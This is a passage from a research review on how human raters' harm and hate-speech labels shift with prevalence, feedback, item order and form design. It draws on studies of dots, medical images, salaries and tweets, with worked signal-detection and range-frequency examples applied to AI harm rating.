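In both experiments, people who had feedback, or had recently had it, also missed some of the clearest targets once targets were rare. A change in how they treated ambiguous items cannot explain these errors. People answered slightly faster at low prevalence, and Lyu and colleagues suspect that haste caused some of the errors. In the shape experiment, sensitivity fell a little in two conditions, for example from 2.59 to 2.33. A harm rater might similarly click past a flagrantly harmful response after seeing hundreds of harmless ones.

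### Skin lesions and blood cells

The next experiments used medical images, for which a correct answer exists even if it is hard to see. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgments from 803 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Many were medical students, and 54 were doctors. Users judged whether a skin lesion was a melanoma (a kind of cancer) or an ordinary mole. Each block had 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% showed melanomas. In half of the blocks, users learned after each answer whether they were right.

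With feedback, users set a clearly higher boundary for melanoma when melanomas were rare, so they missed more of them. Without feedback, the average boundary was 0.34 at high prevalence and 0.31 at low prevalence, where 0 is the neutral point halfway between the centers of the two bell curves. This tiny difference is in the direction Levari and colleagues would predict, but it was not statistically significant.

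Wolfe's design may have made a widening of the category hard to detect. Prevalence did not fall within a block, and each block had only 80 images. In Levari's dot experiments, students first got used to a mix with many blue dots, then judged hundreds more dots after blue ones became rarer.

Wolfe mainly wanted to know whether one block would affect the next. After a block with feedback and few melanomas, users had a higher boundary in the next block, whether or not it gave feedback. Their boundary was lower after a block with feedback and many melanomas. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block.

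The influence of feedback also lasted. It was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded when users waited hours or days between blocks. He compares it to education, since people who learn a fact don't forget it within a few hours. Still, the effects were small to moderate, and Wolfe doesn't know whether 80 images with feedback would influence a whole day's work.

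In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested the effect of lowering prevalence within a session. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical specialists to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. Blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 images in each series and 20% of the next 240. The table shows where people's boundaries lay. The figures with feedback are calculated from the published regression and combine people who had feedback first with people who had it second.

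| People and condition | Boundary at 50% | Boundary at 20% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, with feedback | −0.04 | 0.55 | +0.59 |
| Specialists, with feedback | 0.01 | 0.27 | +0.26 |
| Novices, no feedback yet | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Specialists, no feedback yet | 0.37 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| Novices, no feedback after a series with it | 0.89 | 0.91 | +0.02 |
| Specialists, no feedback after a series with it | 0.55 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

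With feedback, the boundary rose significantly in both groups, though less among the specialists. Without feedback, none of the changes were significant. The groups without earlier feedback had only 13 novices and 9 specialists, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest widening. The results still suggest that any widening for these images is much smaller than what younger adults showed with dots.

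The last two rows again show that feedback has a lasting influence. Novices who had just finished a series with feedback began the next one with a boundary of 0.89, far above neutral. Half of the images now showed blast cells, but the novices did not adjust their boundary without feedback.

### When people know how rare the targets are

People can also miss rare targets when they get no feedback but know in advance that targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed two experiments in which students judged blood cells without feedback. Before each batch, the students learned what share of the cells were cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average.

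Epping and colleagues took the majority answer of seven randomly chosen students for each image. The majority made fewer errors than individuals did at most levels of prevalence. But when only 10% of cells were cancerous, the majority missed more of the cancerous cells than individuals did, because most students were making the same mistake. If rarity moves every rater's boundary in the same direction, having three to five people judge each item, as NVIDIA did for its preference data, would not remove the drift.

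These results seem to conflict with Levari's warning experiment, in which students knew that blue dots would become less common and still widened their concept of blue. Two differences might explain the different results. Levari's students knew the direction of the change but not the numbers, while the students who judged cells had an exact percentage. Cells also have a correct classification, unlike "blue", which has no agreed boundary.

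Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe reviewed earlier experiments and suggest that the second difference matters. Without feedback or advance knowledge, people reliably widen categories that lack a clear standard, such as a color. Results vary when the standard is somewhat clearer. In three experiments, people without feedback judged whether two photographs showed the same person. One experiment found a widening, one a small widening and one no significant change. But they add that nobody has systematically compared categories with and without a clear standard.

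### Harm rating with and without gold questions

A harm rater who gets no feedback and doesn't know how much of the queue is harmful is in much the same position as the students who judged research proposals. Based on the experiments, this rater should become stricter as harmful responses become rarer. A rater who regularly learns the correct answers to gold questions should become more lenient, if few of the gold items are harmful. Gold questions that the client uses only to score raters in secret provide no feedback, so they should not have this effect.

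The rater from the earlier example, who has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a boundary at the neutral point (0.75), illustrates what such shifts could do. When half of the items are harmful, this rater flags 50% of all items. If the harmful share then falls to 20%, a batch of 1,000 items contains 200 harmful ones. The table applies the changes that novices showed with blood cells, and a larger hypothetical change, to this rater.

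| Change in the boundary | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Share of all items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 181 | 34% |
| Down 0.13, as in novices without feedback | 38 | 214 | 38% |
| Down 0.50, hypothetical | 21 | 321 | 50% |
| Up 0.59, as in novices with feedback | 87 | 72 | 18% |

If the boundary fell by 0.50, the rater would still flag half of the items. A client who looked only at this figure would conclude that the model was as harmful as before, even though the number of harmful responses had fallen by more than half. Levari and colleagues worry that people who work to reduce social problems may similarly fail to notice their own success. With feedback, the client would instead overestimate the improvement, since the flagged share would fall steeply while the rater missed nearly twice as many harmful items as one whose boundary had not moved.

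In most of these experiments, people got feedback on every item or on none, but gold questions usually make up only part of a rater's queue. Epping and colleagues tested a mixed queue in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, in which 290 users looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were gold questions with feedback, and the rest had no feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images without feedback. They appeared in 20% of the gold images for some users and 50% for others.

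The share of gold images that were cancerous changed how users judged the other images. When 20% of the gold images were cancerous, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the normal ones. When 50% were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more normal ones, so the two error rates were much closer together.

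Using more cancerous gold images also raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images users saw, from 20% to 30%. Users became more willing to call a cell cancerous, whereas that rise alone would have made them less willing, as in Levari's reversal experiment. This suggests that feedback on a third of the images outweighed any effect of the overall mix. For harm rating, the share of harmful items among the gold questions, which their designers choose, could therefore matter more than the share in the queue.

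Training could matter for the same reason. If feedback on training samples, such as PLLuM's, works as it did in Wolfe's experiment, raters trained on many harmful examples would start out stricter than raters trained on few. Their first weeks of labels would then partly reflect the mix of training examples. This is a guess, because Wolfe's users got feedback after every image, while PLLuM's annotators got a report on the whole set.

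None of these experiments asked people to compare items, so their results apply less directly to preference pairs. If a wider concept of harm does change which response a rater prefers, the effect should be greatest in pairs where the responses are otherwise close.

Several other differences make the size of any drift in harm rating hard to predict. Dots vary along one dimension, while harmful responses differ in topic, tone and practical detail. If requests about weapons became rare, a rater might grow stricter about weapons, about everything or not at all. The experiments in which participants' concepts widened took place in single sessions, while harm raters may work for months, and nobody knows whether the change would keep growing, level off or disappear overnight. Prevalence also fell sharply in Levari's experiments, from 50% to 6% with dots, and a smaller fall might have less effect.

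The direction of the shift is somewhat easier to predict than its size. The low-prevalence effect with feedback has appeared with colors, shapes, skin lesions and blood cells, in both novices and specialists, so harm raters probably show it too. The widening without feedback is less certain. It was clear for research proposals, which resemble harm judgments most, and weak or absent for medical images, which have clearer right answers. Harm rating is probably closer to the proposals when the guideline is vague and closer to the images when it is detailed. Epping and colleagues caution that the strength and form of these effects may differ in content moderation, which they did not test.

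## What moves the boundary from one item to the next?

Prevalence describes a whole batch, but a rater reads one item at a time, so rarer harm can shift the boundary only through the items the rater has just read or the labels they have just given. There are two theories of how this could happen. In the psychologist Robert Wilson's model, the influences of past items and past answers add up. In range-frequency theory, the rater judges each item by comparing it with the others around it. The evidence again comes from the laboratory, mostly from judgments of colors, bodies and salaries.

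### Contrast and assimilation

An item tends to look milder after a severe one and more severe after a mild one, an effect psychologists call contrast. A rater may let careless advice about painkillers pass just after reading instructions for a pipe bomb, but find the same advice alarming after ten cake recipes.

*Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception* reports a contrast effect in how women judge other women's bodies. Compared with women who trained on images of bodies that were neither underweight nor overweight, women who trained on underweight bodies called about six more images overweight, and women who trained on overweight bodies called about six fewer images overweight.

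Contrast may also affect concepts closer to harm. A 2023 article listed by Brown University is titled *Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma*. Contrast could explain that finding if lesser misfortunes look milder next to terrible ones.

Assimilation pulls a rater's next answer toward the previous one. On a scale, the next score is a little closer to the last, and with yes-or-no labels the rater tends to repeat the last label. The effect can be very weak. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, an answer 30 points higher raised the next answer by one point at most, and earlier answers had no detectable effect.

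Contrast and assimilation usually work against each other. A severe item makes the next one look milder, but the rater has probably just labeled the severe item "harmful", which makes them more likely to choose "harmful" again.

People who learn the correct answers also tend to favor whichever answer was right most recently. This recency effect can be sensible when one item's category helps to predict the next. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck gave people a sorting task with such a pattern and found that people's reliance on recent outcomes adapted to it. If a client's training items arrive in runs, with all the attack prompts together, raters might learn to expect one harmful item to follow another. That expectation would mislead them once the client shuffled the queue.

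### Wilson's model of past items and past answers

Wilson combined contrast and assimilation in one formula in 2018. Devine and colleagues, who count him among their co-authors, print it in their study of older adults. For harm labels, it is equivalent to

chance of "harmful" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

x = bias + a × current item + b × past items + c × past answers

When x is 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either label, and a higher x makes "harmful" more likely. "Past items" is a sum of the severities of earlier items, with less weight on older ones. "Past answers" is a similar sum of the rater's earlier labels, with its own rate of decay.

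Contrast requires a negative b, so that severe past items make a "harmful" rating less likely for the current item, and assimilation requires a positive c. Devine and colleagues write that people with a high b tend to choose the opposite of what they have just seen, which fits the formula only if "high" means strongly negative.

As an illustration, suppose severity runs from −1 (plainly harmless) through 0 (borderline) to 1 (plainly harmful), and a "harmful" label counts as 1 and a "harmless" label as −1. Suppose also that the rater has no bias, that a is 4, b is −1 and c is 0.6, and that in both sums the latest entry counts in full and each earlier entry counts half as much as the one after it. The table shows six items in order, assuming the rater gives the more likely label each time.

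| Item | Severity | Past items | Past answers | Chance of "harmful" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98% | Harmful |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97% | Harmful |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% | Harmless |
| 4 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1% | Harmless |
| 5 | −1 | −0.63 | −1.13 | 2% | Harmless |
| 6 | 0 | −1.31 | −1.56 | 59% | Harmful |

Items 3 and 6 are equally severe, but the rater flags only item 6. Ratings of clear-cut cases hardly change, because the current item affects the rating more than all the earlier items combined.

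With the same labels but no assimilation, the chance of a "harmful" label would have risen from 18% for item 3 to 79% for item 6. With assimilation but no contrast, it would have fallen from 71% to 28%. Contrast with mild recent items therefore tends to widen the concept of harm, while assimilation to past labels, which were mostly "harmless", tends to narrow it.

The same arithmetic applies to a long queue. When half of the items are plainly harmful and half plainly harmless, both sums average 0, and a borderline item has about a 50% chance of being called harmful. If only 10% are harmful, both sums settle around −1.6 and that chance rises to about 65%, so the concept has widened. But if the rater's tendency to repeat themselves were twice as strong, with c at 1.2, the chance would be about 42% and the concept would narrow.

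Wilson found contrast and assimilation even in people who saw a constant mix of items, and used their behavior to predict how much the concept would widen when prevalence fell. He reports that the predictions held for colors, threatening faces and research proposals. This is good evidence that the widening comes from ordinary item-to-item effects rather than from people noticing that something has become rare.

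Devine and colleagues' results only partly support the model. Older adults, whose concept of blue widened less, were more influenced by their past answers than younger adults were (average weights of 0.69 and 0.65), and that influence faded more slowly. These differences are small compared with the difference in behavior. On the research proposals, the task that most resembles harm rating, the age groups behaved differently but the model's estimates for them did not notably differ, so the model explains this task less well than it explains the dots.

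### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, does without a running sum. A person judges an item by its position between the mildest and most severe items in the context, and by the share of items that are milder. The judgment is a compromise between the two:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

where J is the judged severity, R is the item's position in the range, F is its rank and w is the weight on the range. All four run from 0 to 1. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, cite research in which people typically gave range and rank about equal weight, so w is roughly 0.5.

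Suppose a response has a severity of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rater flags anything they judge to have a severity above 0.50.

| Queue | Range position (R) | Rank (F) | Judged severity (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% of items milder, most severe at 100 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 90% of items milder, most severe at 160 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
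| 90% of items milder, most severe at 60 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The rater passes the response when the queue has an even mix of severity, but flags it when most items are milder. Adding a few far more severe items would make the response seem less severe, though not enough to change its label. If an automatic filter removed the worst items before anyone saw them, the response would seem even more severe. Clients who filter a queue to protect their raters might therefore make those raters stricter about the remaining items.

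Birnbaum and Rouvere tested whether an item's rank affects how people judge it or whether people only compare it with the average. They asked 325 people online to imagine working at a company where equally qualified colleagues earned different amounts, and to rate how happy they would be with each of 22 salaries. There were two lists, both running from $40,000 to $52,000, but a salary of $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in one and fourteenth in the other.

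Participants were happier with $46,000 in the list where it ranked fourteenth, even though the average salary in that list was slightly higher. Anyone who compared $46,000 with the average should have been less happy with it there. This result excludes 104 people who gave unusual answers, such as the same rating for every salary. Another experiment changed the highest and lowest salaries and showed that the range also matters. Of the six theories that Birnbaum and Rouvere compared, only range-frequency theory fit all the results.

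Participants also brought their own context to the ratings. Among full-time workers, those who earned more than $52,000 rated the same salaries lower than those who earned less did. Some people rated every salary at the bottom of the scale and commented that nobody could live on so little. By analogy, a rater who used to moderate terrorist videos may have a much wider range of harm in mind than a colleague who has only worked on a helpfulness project, and so may find the same response milder.

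Levari's own later research, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), supports this theory. According to *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025), he made one category rarer while adding more extreme members to it, and the widening shrank or disappeared.

Both results are possible under the formula. With 90% of items milder, the response's rank alone adds 0.45 to its judged severity, so extending the range could not bring it back to 0.40. If only 60% were milder, its judged severity would be 0.50, and extending the range to 200 would bring it back to 0.40.

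However, Levari's result does not rule out Wilson's model, because rare but extreme items reduce the widening in both theories. Suppose that in the queue with 10% harmful items, those items had a severity of 3 instead of 1. Past items would then average −1.2 instead of −1.6, and the chance that the rater flags a borderline item would fall from 65% to about 56%.

Two of the experiments in Mühlbauer's conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, replicated the widening of "blue". The theories were again hard to separate, because range-frequency theory could predict the size and time course of the widening, but so could criterion-setting theory, in which people adjust their boundary from one item to the next.

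### A moving boundary or a changed impression?

A rater who flags more items may have lowered their boundary, or the items may look worse to them. In signal detection theory, these two changes are hard to tell apart because raising every item's signal by 0.3 produces the same labels as lowering the boundary by 0.3.

In *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments*, Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) argue that the boundary moves. One of their reasons is that the widening also occurs with written material, such as research proposals and, in Levari (2022), news stories that people judged for truthfulness. Visual adaptation, in which the eye and brain get used to what they have been looking at, can't explain those cases.

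But impressions may change too. Mühlbauer asked people to judge how similar colors were, without sorting them into categories. Their judgments depended on whether the two color categories were equally common or one made up 90% of the items.

A rater who only lowers their boundary will still rank the two responses in a preference pair in the same order. In range-frequency theory, the order also stays the same, but the apparent distance between the responses changes. Birnbaum and Rouvere found that ratings rose most steeply where salaries were most crowded together.

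Suppose 90% of a queue lies evenly between severities of 0 and 40, and the rest between 40 and 100. With w at 0.5, two responses at 10 and 30 would seem 0.33 apart, compared with 0.20 in an even queue. Two responses at 60 and 80 would seem only 0.12 apart. A rater who mostly saw mild responses would therefore exaggerate the differences between them and understate the differences between seriously harmful ones. This could change how strongly the rater prefers one response over another and, if they were also weighing harm against helpfulness, which one they choose.

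### How long does the influence last?

If an item's influence halves with each new item, as in the worked sequence, an item from ten places back has almost no influence. A rater who moved from attack tests to everyday questions would adjust within a few items, and would adjust back just as fast on returning to attack tests.

Other evidence suggests that people draw on more than the previous item. Devine, Germain and colleagues report that Levari found in 2022 that a model based on a longer history of items predicted people's judgments better than one based only on the previous item. Wolfe describes an earlier search experiment in which prevalence changed gradually over 1,000 trials. Boundaries lagged behind the change, which suggested that people were relying on the last two or three dozen trials. In his skin-lesion study, feedback had a lasting effect, which suggests an even slower process.

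How long the influence lasts determines what kind of drift to expect. If only the last few dozen items influenced a rater, the boundary would shift with the mix of items in the queue and recover when the old mix returned. Albrecht and Spektor note that range-frequency accounts leave open whether context permanently restructures a category or only affects judgments temporarily. Temporary shifts could still have permanent effects if raters store their own labels as examples, as exemplar theories allow. A response that a rater flagged during a week with few harmful items could then serve as an example of harm in judgments made long afterwards.

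### Why minimizing errors has the opposite effect

When harmful items are rare, an ambiguous item is probably harmless, so people trying to be accurate would label more ambiguous items harmless. People instead shift toward labeling them harmful, so trying to be accurate doesn't explain why the boundary moves.

Signal detection theory gives the boundary that minimizes the total number of errors:

t = d' ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d'

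where p is the prevalence of harmful items and ln is the natural logarithm. For a rater with a d' of 1.5, the best boundary is 0.75 when half of the items are harmful and 2.21 when 10% are. In a batch of 1,000 items with 100 harmful ones, moving the boundary from 0.75 to 2.21 would cut the rater's errors from about 227 to 88. It would also mean missing 76 of the 100 harmful items instead of 23.

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a neural network that learns to minimize errors would behave like people. They used a long short-term memory network, which processes items in order and retains some information about earlier ones. It learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, divided at 0.5. Both categories were equally common in the first 500 examples, but 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half.

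The network then sorted a new set in which high numbers were again rare. It correctly identified nearly all of the 838 low numbers but only 61% of the 161 high ones. It had narrowed the rare category, whereas people without feedback tend to widen it. Changing the network's size, the length of the sequences and the training mix made no important difference.

Albrecht and Spektor conclude that simple learning from sequences isn't enough to produce the human effect. They suggest that the effect may also require something like prior beliefs or internal feedback, and they acknowledge that a more complex network might behave differently. The comparison with people is also imperfect because the network had learned from correct labels, although it received no feedback during the test. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with shapes, people who had previously received feedback didn't widen the rare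 category either.

If a rater flags more borderline responses when harm becomes rarer, a simple explanation is contrast, in which the rater judges each response partly by the ones around it. The rater isn't learning how common harm is and adjusting their guesses to be right more often, because that would have made them more lenient.

### Why some categories move more than others

Judgments of bodies suggest that contrast with recent items isn't all that matters, since contrast alone should shift every category in much the same way. In the 2022 experiment by Devine, Germain and colleagues, the share of women in one group who called a particular normal-weight body overweight rose from 11% to 25% after thin bodies became much more common. In the group that saw a constant mix, it rose only from 8% to 9%. Clearer Thinking later repeated the experiment and found a weaker result.

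The same team then ran an experiment with 164 young men (Devine, Germain and colleagues, 2024, *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*). As muscular bodies became more common, the men increasingly judged average bodies as not muscular. Their judgments of who was overweight did not shift in this way.

Albrecht and Spektor cite this work as evidence that the widening occurs in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, which holds for weight but not for muscle. They suggest that stereotypes and other learned expectations may determine which categories can move. Both results fit that idea, since the media present thinness as an ideal for women and muscularity as one for men. But the lack of an effect for men's weight comes from a single experiment, and the idea needs a direct test.

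Harm raters might likewise have firm boundaries for some subjects and loose ones for others. Instructions for making a nerve agent may seem harmful whatever else is in the queue. Standards for insults, dubious medical tips and dark humor are less settled, so nearby items could influence those labels more. An overall flag rate could hide a large shift in one of these subjects.

### Do slow judgments protect raters?

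In the study of men, a statistical model of choices and response times linked the shift to less cautious answers about muscularity. If haste contributes to the effect, people who take longer should show less of it. The small effect for research proposals, which people judged slowly, fits this pattern.

Wilson's formula doesn't account for speed, because its sums fade with each new item, however long that item takes. Fading with time alone can't explain the pattern either, at least if influence fades as fast as in the worked sequence. Dots appeared about 0.85 seconds apart. If an item lost half of its influence in that time, it would keep less than 2% after the five seconds between proposals. Proposals would then have produced almost no widening, but Levari's students and Devine's younger adults both showed some.

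Whether the influence of earlier items fades with the number of items judged or with time matters a great deal when each rating takes minutes. A rater who spends three minutes on each pair of responses judges 20 pairs an hour. If the boundary depends on the last two or three dozen items, it reflects more than an hour of work, and a morning with few harmful responses could affect labels after lunch. If the influence fades within seconds, the rater judges each pair almost independently of earlier ones, though the contrast between its two responses still matters. Devine and colleagues point out that real judgments are often hours or days apart, and that researchers still need to test whether the effect lasts across such gaps.

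## How much do harm labels shift in real annotation work?

Laboratory experiments help explain why a boundary moves, but they don't show how many labels will change in a real project. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who label hate speech on Twitter. Hate speech, like harm in AI outputs, has a disputed boundary, and annotators judge it item by item after reading a short definition. Other studies cover sentiment (whether a post is positive or negative), manipulation and everyday photographs. None of these studies followed the preference raters AI companies employ.

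The studies also measure different things. If raters label more of the same posts "hate speech" in one setup than in another, their boundary for hate speech has probably moved, although a loss of sensitivity can also change that share. Accuracy is a better guide to sensitivity, but measuring it requires known answers, which barely exist for hate speech, unlike for photographs of cats. Agreement between raters is the least specific measure, because it can fall when one person's boundary moves or when everyone pays less attention.

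### The order of the questions

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the structure of a labeling task changes how much hate speech people find. A conference presentation of the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), describes the design. The researchers recruited 1,007 annotators through Prolific, and each labeled the same 20 tweets. One group chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither". A second group answered a question about hate speech first, and were asked about offensive language only if they said no. A third group started with offensive language, and were asked about hate speech only if they said yes.

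Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the results. The last column below is the remainder.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The order of the questions changed the hate speech share by 7.3 percentage points. When the question about offensiveness came first, the "offensive only" share was the lowest of the three, and the extra labels went to "neither". This counts against the explanation that annotators who have just called a tweet offensive feel less need to call it hate speech as well, because that would have raised the "offensive only" share.

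Effort may explain this better. In the second layout, a "yes" to hate speech finished the tweet, while a "no" led to another question. In the third layout, a "no" to offensive language finished it. Both shifts were toward the answer that saved the annotator a question. *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes how some survey respondents deliberately give wrong answers to later questions to shorten the survey, which researchers call motivated misreporting. If the annotators did the same, part of the 7.3 points comes from avoiding questions and not from a different idea of hate speech.

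The experiment by Kern and colleagues largely removed this incentive, because annotators had to judge whether each tweet was hateful and whether it was offensive, and could mark it as both. The 917 annotators each labeled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Each tweet got three labels in each of five layouts.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
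| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

With two screens per tweet, the order of the questions changed the hate speech share by only 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report that this gap is statistically significant (t = 5.93). A simple comparison of two groups of about 9,000 labels would give a t of only about 2, so the evidence for the gap may be weaker than it looks. The smaller gap fits the effort explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tweets also differed from those in the 2022 experiment.

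The wider spread, from 26.8% to 33.5%, comes from how much each layout focused annotators on hate speech. On the single screen, they could tick one label and move on without considering the other. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report the same weakness in select-all-that-apply survey questions. Annotators who judged all their tweets for hate speech before doing anything else found the most hate speech.

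We can compare this spread with the laboratory results if we assume that the apparent hatefulness of the 3,000 tweets follows a single bell curve. Moving from 26.8% to 33.5% then corresponds to lowering the boundary by about 0.19 standard deviations, which is also the gap in the 2022 experiment. Novices who judged blood cells with feedback moved their boundary by 0.59, but that figure is in standard deviations within each category, so it isn't strictly comparable.

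Neither experiment shows drift, because each annotator used one layout throughout, but both show that the boundary between flagged and unflagged items depends partly on the form. A client who redesigned the form halfway through a project would see the share of flagged items jump, and might blame the raters. Kern and colleagues call this "researcher-induced concept drift". Some details of a form don't seem to affect the labels. In the 2022 experiment, half of the annotators had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% of them chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

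Forms for rating AI outputs often require more work for one answer than for another. If raters must write an explanation only when they mark a response harmful, they have a reason to mark it harmless. Beck (2025) reports a similar effect in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*. People checking labels presented as AI-generated were less likely to correct a label when flagging an error also meant supplying the right value.

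### The items just before

The 2022 experiment also contains the most direct test of contrast in harm-like labels. Eckman and colleagues report that annotators who had first seen less hateful tweets labeled a set of middling tweets "hate speech" 51% of the time, while those who had first seen more hateful tweets gave the same set that label 33% of the time.

On the same rough conversion, this is a shift of about 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of question order. The laboratory experiments would predict a shift in this direction. In the presentation, the result is called "some evidence", with no significance test and no count of the judgments behind each percentage. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter later described it as preliminary. The annotators seem to have moved their boundary, but without correct answers nobody can check whether they also became worse at telling the tweets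 apart.

The order was deliberate in that experiment. In ordinary projects, the client usually shuffles the items, so the question is whether each item still influences the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in several existing datasets. Their method was to predict each label from the correct one and the worker's previous one:

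current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × correct label

If workers judge each item on its merits, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means workers tend to repeat labels, and a negative one means they tend to alternate. For yes-or-no tasks, the right-hand side gives the log odds of a "yes" instead of the label itself.

In two of the datasets, workers made yes-or-no judgments. They decided whether one sentence followed from another in the first, and which of two events came earlier in the second. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second. A worker with a 50% chance of saying "yes" after a "no" would have a 46% chance of saying it after a "yes" in the first task and a 36% chance in the second.

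Mathur and colleagues offer two explanations, contrast and the gambler's fallacy. In the gambler's fallacy, people expect a short run of answers to look as mixed as a long one, so after one "yes" a "no" seems due. Other researchers have found signs of this in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Contrast depends on how severe the last item was, while the gambler's fallacy depends only on how the rater labeled it. The regressions include the previous label but not the previous item's severity, so they can't separate the two explanations.

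Machine translation scores showed the opposite effect. Workers rated how well each translation preserved the meaning on a 100-point scale, and their scores leaned slightly toward the previous score. β₁ was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for workers whose data the original researchers had rejected. Among reliable workers, the influence fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were still learning to use the scale at the start.

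Of these tasks, the closest to harm rating was scoring news headlines for anger, disgust, fear and other emotions. Mathur and colleagues found no significant influence of the previous headline among workers whose scores tracked the experts' reasonably well. They suggest that the six other scores a worker gave in between may have diluted the influence, or that the dataset was too small. Asking several questions per item may therefore give some protection against the influence of the previous item, but this is a guess based on a null result.

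In a shuffled queue, effects like these make labels inconsistent but don't make them drift. An item is as likely to follow a mild one as a severe one, so the errors largely cancel across a dataset. They don't cancel for individual items if every rater sees the same order. Mathur and colleagues found that individual workers scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one, and the gap was still 0.12 when the scores of 15 workers were averaged. A reward model learns from individual items, so a fixed order could teach it small errors that raters seem to agree on.

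### Within one session

A co-authored 2024 study in Beck's thesis found that annotators became significantly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through a hate speech task, though the effect was small. This fits the definition of drift better than any result from the layout experiments, because the change ran in one direction over time.

The cause is less clear. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that practice might make labelers more careful, while boredom might lead them to take more shortcuts. In a task where most statements don't qualify, answering "no" is a natural shortcut. Annotators might also have raised their threshold for calling a statement hateful after reading several hateful ones, as a contrast effect would predict.

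A rater can also lose a lot of skill while the share of items they flag falls only slightly. In the earlier example, a rater whose d' halves would then miss half of the harmful items, but the flagged share would only fall from 28% to 25%, because most flags are false alarms at 10% prevalence. A client who watched the flag rate might not notice the loss of skill.

To measure a loss of skill directly, researchers need a task with right answers. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) analyzed the records behind CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Because the records preserve the order of the answers, the researchers could compare each person's first 100 answers with their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 18 people, nine of whom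 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

That is 0.7% of the workers, or 0.35% counting only those who passed the checks. If everyone had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce one or two such falls, so most of the 18 probably got worse. Other people labeled the same photographs accurately, so the photographs didn't cause the falls. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered.

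These are losses of sensitivity or attention. Photographs of trucks don't vary in severity, so there was no boundary to move. It is somewhat reassuring that more than 99% of the workers showed no such collapse. But the task was easy and repetitive, and Mou and colleagues were looking for large drops to simulate unreliable experts. Labeling two hundred photographs is also much less work than reading long responses for a day.

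Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning, so their false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 28%. In signal detection terms, this corresponds to a drop of about 0.37 in the boundary for flagging a case. In Beck's hate speech study, by contrast, annotators flagged less as they went on. The radiologists' false alarms might also have risen because tiredness made their judgments noisier. The share of cancers they caught would help to distinguish this from a lower boundary.

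Fatigue therefore does not shift labels in a fixed direction that a client could correct for. The direction may depend on which mistake the rater fears more. An unsure radiologist has good reason to call the patient back, while a crowd worker unsure about a tweet may lose nothing by letting it pass. For hate speech, Mou and colleagues had no comparable record of one person's accuracy over a controlled sequence, so they invented three curves for their simulations. Accuracy declines steadily in one, rises and then falls in another, and improves with practice in the third.

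### The same items, weeks later

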